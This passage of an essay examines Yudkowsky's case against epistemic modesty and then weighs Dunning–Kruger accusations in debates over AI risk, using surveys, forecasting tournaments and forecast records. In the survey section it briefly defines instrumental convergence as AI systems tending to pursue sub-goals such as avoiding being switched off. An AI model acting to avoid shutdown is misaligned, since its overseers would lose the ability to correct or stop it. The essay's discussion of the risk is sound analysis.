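Yudkowsky uses Japan to show that he could identify such a case. A friend he calls John asked how he claimed to know that the Bank of Japan was wrong, when an ageing population or the low number of working women might explain the slump. Less than a month later, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the bank set out to double the money supply. According to *Inadequacy and Modesty*, real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) had been declining but immediately grew by 2.3 percent.

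Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked this against official figures. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0 percent in 2013, but Barnett found no significant change in the trend after Kuroda arrived, and no significant effect on unemployment. The Bank of Japan was aiming for 2 percent inflation, but there was no substantial and sustained rise in prices until at least 2022. *Bank of Japan's Monetary Policy to Work on Expectations* (2023), an economist's account, likewise describes the bank trying and failing to reach the target between 2013 and 2022.

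Barnett does not say that the bank was wrong to create more money. Scott Sumner, the economist whose blog had persuaded Yudkowsky, replied that the new policy did raise real GDP. He would have expected economic growth to slow because Japan's working-age population was growing more slowly, and unemployment fell to low levels. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong, but Yudkowsky's "trillions of dollars" in losses also seemed excessive to him. Japan's annual output was about $5 trillion, so if bad policy kept it 1 percent too low, the loss would take 40 years to reach $2 trillion, or eight years at 5 percent.

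The bank has since admitted to mistakes in a review published in December 2024, and Tsuru's *The 2% Price Stability Goal Was Too Challenging* praises its frankness. The admission doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky was right about the bank, because the review covers 25 years, which include both the policy he attacked and the one he praised.

One LessWrong reader suggested that Yudkowsky's prediction was never tested, since a policy loose enough to satisfy him would have produced more inflation. This seems the fairest verdict, and it does not undermine the argument about incentives. It is more damaging to his claim that a sophisticated reader can recognise the right economics blogger without agonising about the Dunning–Kruger effect, because he misjudged the evidence in an example he had chosen himself and called "cherry-picked".

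The example was also not very immodest. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Nobel laureates had criticised the bank's policy, so someone following Lewis could have reached the same opinion by deferring to other economists.

### Pat Modesto and the hero licence

Yudkowsky's *Hero Licensing* (2017) is an imaginary conversation set in 2010, when he was starting *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction with unusually rational characters. A masked stranger, who is Yudkowsky from 2014, says that it will, among other things, have more reviews than any of the other 500,000 or so Harry Potter stories on a popular fan-fiction site. The younger Yudkowsky gives success on this scale a 10 percent chance. Pat Modesto, who knows the fan-fiction world well, thinks 0.1 percent would be generous.

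Pat dismisses 99 percent of the stories as bad or uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious rivals. He grants that Yudkowsky could get into the top tenth of those, which gives him a 1 in 500 chance, then halves that to 1 in 1,000 to allow for other sites. Yudkowsky instead bases his estimate on the bets he would make. He would bet on success at 20 to 1 and would be nervous about offering anyone else 4 to 1, so he settles near the geometric mean, √(20 × 4), or about 9 to 1 against.

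Pat then multiplies the chances that Yudkowsky stays enthusiastic (80 percent), writes fast enough (50 percent), conveys the story he has in mind (25 percent) and learns quickly enough (50 percent). This gives 5 percent, before considering whether readers will like the story. A critic can make almost any project look hopeless by listing enough steps this way. Yudkowsky objects that these steps depend on one another, and that the story could succeed even if some of them fail.

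Pat also asks what entitles Yudkowsky to his estimate. Yudkowsky has never written Harry Potter fan fiction, hasn't consulted any of its leading authors, and hasn't even read all of the original books. He calls this "demanding to see my hero license", because Pat wants him to have the status that comes with success before he tries to succeed.

Yudkowsky's complaint about the Dunning–Kruger effect is more serious. A critic can pick a reference class in which nearly everyone fails, then treat any reason for thinking this case is different as another sign of overconfidence. He calls this an "inescapable epistemic trap". When Pat reminds him that being wrong feels just like being right, he answers that people can say this just as easily to someone who is right.

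Pat can reasonably reply that no lottery player could convince him that they were going to win, including the one who does. His low estimate isn't mistaken just because nobody can argue him out of it. The trap is a fault only when a person has relevant evidence and the critic won't consider it. Yudkowsky had such evidence, since he had read the most admired competing stories and was writing his own unusually quickly.

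When Pat asks whether his probabilities are any good, Yudkowsky cites a test in which he gave ten ranges, each meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing the true answer. Exactly one missed. He also cites a study by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, in which 88 percent of participants were systematically overconfident. He thinks that with practice he could match the other 12 percent.

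This result is better evidence than a feeling, because a badly overconfident person would rarely get it. Someone whose ranges contain the answer 90 percent of the time has a 39 percent chance of missing exactly once in ten (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹). That chance is only 1 percent if the ranges contain the answer half the time, but 12 percent if they contain it 70 percent of the time, so the test is weaker evidence against mild overconfidence. The test also does little to distinguish a 10 percent chance of literary success from a 0.1 percent chance, which would take dozens of comparable projects.

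The story did succeed, which at face value favours the 10 percent estimate over Pat's by 100 to 1. But Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he knew the outcome, and admits that he would not have put his hopes in those terms in 2010. Some story has to be the most reviewed, and its author can always write a dialogue like this afterwards. A fair test would need a list of his ambitious projects made in advance, including those that later failed, like the sunk-cost lesson.

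### Can a problem be both important and neglected?

Pat is more hopeful about Yudkowsky's other project, AI alignment, which means getting AI systems smarter than humans to pursue their operators' goals. Because so few people work on it, Pat thinks making a useful contribution should be easier than writing the top fan fiction. Maude Stevens, a passer-by, finds this ridiculous. Both claim to be taking the outside view, but Pat counts only the people working directly on alignment, while Maude counts everyone in computer science.

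Maude argues that if alignment were as important as Yudkowsky claims, he would not be one of the only people working on it. She first says that other researchers are already handling it, then suggests that funders have examined the problem and dismissed it, and finally that they have sensibly decided to wait. Yudkowsky asks where the funders' analyses are. The stranger points out that no funder is paid less for ignoring an important problem.

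The argument from incentives works well against Maude's inference, which needs something like a stock market for research topics, where somebody would profit from picking up any important problem that others had missed. Academic funding doesn't work like that. But people neglect unimportant problems too, so answering Maude only removes one reason to dismiss alignment. The case for working on it has to come from arguments about AI. Yudkowsky also wrote Maude's lines, so refuting her shows less than refuting a real opponent would.

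### Fear of failure and status

Near the end of the book, Yudkowsky attributes part of modesty's appeal to "anxious underconfidence", a fear of failing that is out of proportion to the consequences. He once met someone who liked physics but was training as a nurse because they were sure they could succeed at nursing. Another person considered spending three months preparing when they could have tried a single job interview to see how it went.

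Yudkowsky blames the rest on "status regulation", an urge to put down people who act above their rank. As evidence, he says he hears many accusations of overconfidence but few of underconfidence, though both are errors. He estimates that about 90 percent of his advice to people he meets is to be more ambitious.

These are Yudkowsky's impressions of the people around him. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought overconfidence was much more common. If half of people are 90 percent sure of something and the other half are 90 percent sure of the opposite, only half of them are right. Another commenter replied that groups differ, and that Yudkowsky also considers internet commenters overconfident.

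Having a motive to believe something doesn't make it false. Averaging the estimates of two equally reliable people improves accuracy whether or not they are anxious about status. People who enjoy feeling exceptional also have a motive to reject modesty. Yudkowsky largely accepts this, and he puts the diagnosis of status anxiety after his other arguments because he thinks it bad form to explain why people believe something before showing that it is wrong.

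### What superforecasters show

Yudkowsky says he would take modesty very seriously if he saw a sensible formal theory behind it and its advocates outperforming him and other people. A commenter suggested that he test his own approach in a forecasting tournament like those the psychologist Philip Tetlock had used to identify "superforecasters", people who predict world events unusually well year after year. The commenter argued that those tournaments' results favour modesty, because a careful combination of many forecasts beats almost every individual.

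Others thought that the existence of superforecasters favours Yudkowsky, since superforecasters do better by trusting their own methods. But modest people don't have to believe that everyone is equally good, so they can give superforecasters more weight because of their record, as Lewis would.

The commenters also disagreed about "extremising", which means pushing a group's average forecast further from 50 percent. This improves ordinary forecasters' average but makes superforecasters' average worse. One explanation is that superforecasters have already made the adjustment by learning from one another. Suppose two people start out believing that a coin is roughly fair, as firmly as if they had seen ten heads and ten tails. Each then sees a different set of 20 flips, 18 of them heads, and estimates the chance of heads at 28/40, or 70 percent. If each takes the other's evidence as seriously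 as their own, both should move to 46/60, or 77 percent, while someone who ignores the other person stays at 70. Superforecasters may therefore be more extreme because they are modest enough to learn from one another, or they may be more extreme because they ignore weaker forecasters. The effect of extremising alone can't show which is true.

Tetlock's advice also falls between the two positions. *Book review* (2017), on the blog Bayesian Investor, points out that Yudkowsky tends to contrast the outside view with good theories, while Tetlock recommends combining them. Superforecasters search for comparable cases even when an event looks unique.

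The same research gives Yudkowsky one strong point. Tetlock found that a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself was the best predictor of becoming a superforecaster, about three times as powerful as intelligence. How a person reasons is therefore evidence of how accurate they will be, and Rule M would require them to ignore it. But tournament questions get answers fairly soon, so forecasters can check whether their methods work. Lewis and Yudkowsky differ most over questions on which hardly anyone has a track record.

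## Who is accused of Dunning–Kruger in arguments about AI, and can the charge be checked?

Nobody has a track record on whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so people who disagree about it often argue about who is qualified to have an opinion. A Dunning–Kruger charge is the claim that an opponent is too unskilled in a subject to notice it. Checking the charge requires knowing which skill matters, and people who make it about AI have different skills in mind.

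### The accusations

The developer Christian Heilmann named the effect in the title of a blog post dated 30 October 2025, *AI is Dunning-Kruger as a service*, which readers discussed on the technology forum Hacker News. The title is a jibe at AI products, not at anyone's forecast. The accusations that follow are about AI risk or the pace of progress, and the accusers question an opponent's competence without naming the effect. These accusations come more from press interviews, forum comments and anonymous survey answers than from careful argument.

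The accusation closest to a real Dunning–Kruger charge is against people who dismiss the risks of AI. In *AI Risk Denialism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, writes that most AI researchers are experts in one branch of the field, such as computer vision. He argues that this doesn't make them experts in AI safety, just as "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert". He considers knowledge of safety theory the relevant skill.

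An anonymous AI expert made a charge in the other direction in a survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* After reading a passage that predicted the future of AI from past trends, the expert wrote, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." Here the missing skill is forecasting, or scientific reasoning in general.

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told MIT Technology Review that fear of an AI takeover was "preposterously ridiculous". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told ABC News that much of the talk of extinction was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". Both remarks appear in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). People take LeCun's opinion seriously mainly because he builds AI systems,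 so anyone who defers to him is treating the ability to build them as the relevant skill.

Other attacks are about motives. François Chollet, another AI researcher, compares people who predict doom to cults that await the end of the world, according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. The forum user Analemma_ writes that LeCun has made opposing such people too much of his identity and that this makes his predictions worse. Either charge could be true of someone highly skilled, so evidence about skill can't settle it.

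### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

If Yampolskiy is right, AI researchers who dismiss the risks should know less about safety research than those who worry about them. Severin Field looked for this pattern in a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated their familiarity with four machine-learning terms and four safety terms, and said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

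Many respondents didn't know the basic safety ideas. "Instrumental convergence" is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21 percent said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Respondents who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

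Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing this research than from disagreeing with it. But a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers, and with 111 people the true correlation could easily be between −0.05 and −0.40. Some of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, who made up 9 percent of the sample and mostly came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

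Even a strong correlation wouldn't show who is right. People who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and the people who coined these terms were worried too. Knowledge of astrological vocabulary probably correlates with belief in astrology, but that doesn't make astronomers wrong about the planets. Participants also rated their own familiarity with the terms, and self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know.

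An experiment within the survey comes closer to testing cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts: three warnings about technology and a news article that didn't discuss extinction. If sceptics were unconvinced only because they didn't know the arguments, the warnings should have changed their minds. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against Yampolskiy, because the reading took less than five minutes.

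A sceptic could also make the charge against the most worried participants, who knew slightly less about machine learning. The two camps overlap. 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Specialists against superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. From June to October they made forecasts, explained them and argued in teams. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts on AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists:

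| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. The experts weren't a random sample. According to a reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which quotes the full report, 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement were already worried about AI. The superforecasters had better records, but those records were on questions that resolved within about two years.

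Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. This gives the sceptics only limited support, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

By 2025, the answers to 38 shorter-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

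| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the specialists were less wrong. The Olympiad result alone favours the specialists' forecast by nearly 4 to 1. However, the four questions are not independent tests, because fast progress would raise the scores on all of them.

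Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, although one anonymous expert had thought that no scientific person would extrapolate. The formula did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

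Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risk, and this is the most important result for the Dunning–Kruger charge. Someone's record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore little reason to trust or dismiss their estimate of the chance of extinction.

### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel every month. The panel started with 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In August and September 2025, panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. The median expert said 10 percent by 2027 and 20 percent by 2030 (the panel's *Wave 2* report, 2025), and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

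This happened a year later, when on 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Some 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026).

Events with a 10 percent chance happen, so this doesn't prove that the panel was overconfident, but it favours the quarter of experts who had given at least even odds by 2030. Some of the doubters had argued that AI would first need an entirely new design or a kind of creativity it lacked, and that reasoning now looks poor. Others had pointed out that the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, which is a sound point about the wording of the question but isn't evidence about AI.

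AI came close to another forecast within weeks. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR, which runs the test, reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The figures are in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

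The same survey asked experts and superforecasters when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it came this century. AGI here means AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert said 2050 and superforecasters said 2047, so superforecasters were no longer the more sceptical group on this question. The comparison with 2022 is rough because the newer panel of experts includes economists and policy researchers.

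Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports forecasts of about 90 percent for the year's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. The actual best score was about 80 percent.

In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Part of the disagreement about catastrophe is therefore about the speed of progress, which evidence can settle within a few years. But even 10 percent is far below the estimates of people like Yampolskiy, and speed can't explain that gap.

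### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky thinks that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argues that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky about this. Garfinkel thinks deference is generally reasonable, especially for people who haven't studied the arguments, but he thinks Yudkowsky has a mixed record and tends to express dramatic views too confidently. Among the failures he lists, Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and believed that his own small team could build AGI before 2010. Yudkowsky was also confident that AI would advance in a sudden, local jump without much computing power.

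This is better criticism than a bare Dunning–Kruger charge because readers can check each prediction. Its weakness, common in lists of failures, is that the critic chose which ones to include. The forecast about AGI was at least twelve years old when Garfinkel wrote, and the forecaster could have learned a lot in that time.

Some readers accepted that Yudkowsky's record is mixed but rejected the conclusion that he deserves no more deference than any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk. One reply distinguished whether he is an unusually original thinker from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. A reader who believes only the first could read him for ideas and get probabilities elsewhere. In his later reflections, Garfinkel said he would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

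Yudkowsky's disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gives a fairer test because both men stated their forecasts in advance. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. They chose the question because Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps.

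AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. A year later, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026).

If Christiano's 8 percent and Yudkowsky's 16 percent are taken at face value, the result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by 2 to 1. It favours him over the median superforecaster, who gave 2.3 percent, by about 7 to 1. Someone who had thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to be the better judge of AI progress would now put the chance that Yudkowsky is better at about two thirds. That is a real change, but it comes from one question, and Yudkowsky also thought gold by 2025 was more likely not to happen.

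It also provides little evidence about extinction, because a person can be right that AI will soon be very capable and wrong about what it will then do. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares on this second point, mainly for making claims that can't be falsified. If a theory of catastrophe makes no predictions that could fail before the catastrophe, nobody can use a track record to show that its author is competent or incompetent. Matthew Barnett, who also checked Yudkowsky's claims about Japan, and his two co-authors have a stake in this dispute, because they published the essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company whose work, they say, critics accuse of endangering the world.

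### When the experts change their minds

Somebody who deferred to computer scientists in 2010, as Maude does in Yudkowsky's dialogue, would have had little reason to worry about AI.

By May 2023, the three researchers who had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on the methods behind modern AI disagreed about its dangers. *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous to humanity* (2023) reports that Yoshua Bengio had endorsed a pause in research on more powerful systems and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers, while Yann LeCun was calling people who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers". All three were among the best AI researchers in the world, so at least one of them must have been badly wrong about the risk for some reason other than not knowing how AI works.

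The heads of the leading laboratories also came to support a slowdown in 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

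Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who also study AI for a living, disagree with both the alarm and the complacency. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, so the mathematical successes of 2026 don't refute their argument. Being skilled at building AI doesn't make someone an authority on how fast a hospital or a law firm will reorganise itself. Economists and historians of technology may be better guides to that.

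Somebody who follows Lewis can accept all this. People who defer to experts should change their minds when the experts do, and a rule is not flawed because it gives new answers to new evidence. The change is more awkward for anyone who treated a minority view as proof of incompetence. In 2010, hardly any computer scientists worried about AI, and a critic could have used that to support such a charge against Yudkowsky. Sixteen years later the critic would need different evidence, though nothing about Yudkowsky's abilities in 2010 has changed. The laboratory leaders still do not share his view, because they want to go more slowly while he expects disaster.

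### Overrating work done with AI

People now use AI to read papers, check arguments and write replies, which could change how competent they feel. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the same test without AI, but those people were from an earlier, separate sample in a large study by Jansen and colleagues.

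Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared, based on a mathematical model of how well people judge their own answers. In that model, weak performers were no longer worse at judging their answers than strong ones. The raw scores still show some of the old pattern, since the 110 people in the lowest group overestimated their score by 4.5 points and the 22 in the highest by only 1.7. However, the top performers no longer underestimated their scores.

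Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and less accurate in judging their own scores. The study didn't test that knowledge, so it can't show whether people overrate what they know about AI. It does suggest that feeling well informed about AI doesn't keep people from overrating their performance when they use it.

A second experiment had its own comparison group, with about half of some 500 participants working with AI and half without. Participants could earn extra money by judging their performance accurately, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reviews both experiments and rejects the popular idea that AI simply makes the Dunning–Kruger effect worse. Koch argues that people judge themselves by the quality of what they produce, and that AI lets beginners produce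 work that looks like an expert's, so beginners and experts end up about equally confident.

The overconfidence may be specific to certain tasks. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and on average they guessed too low. The group without AI underestimated its scores by 0.93 of a question and the ordinary AI group by 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance.
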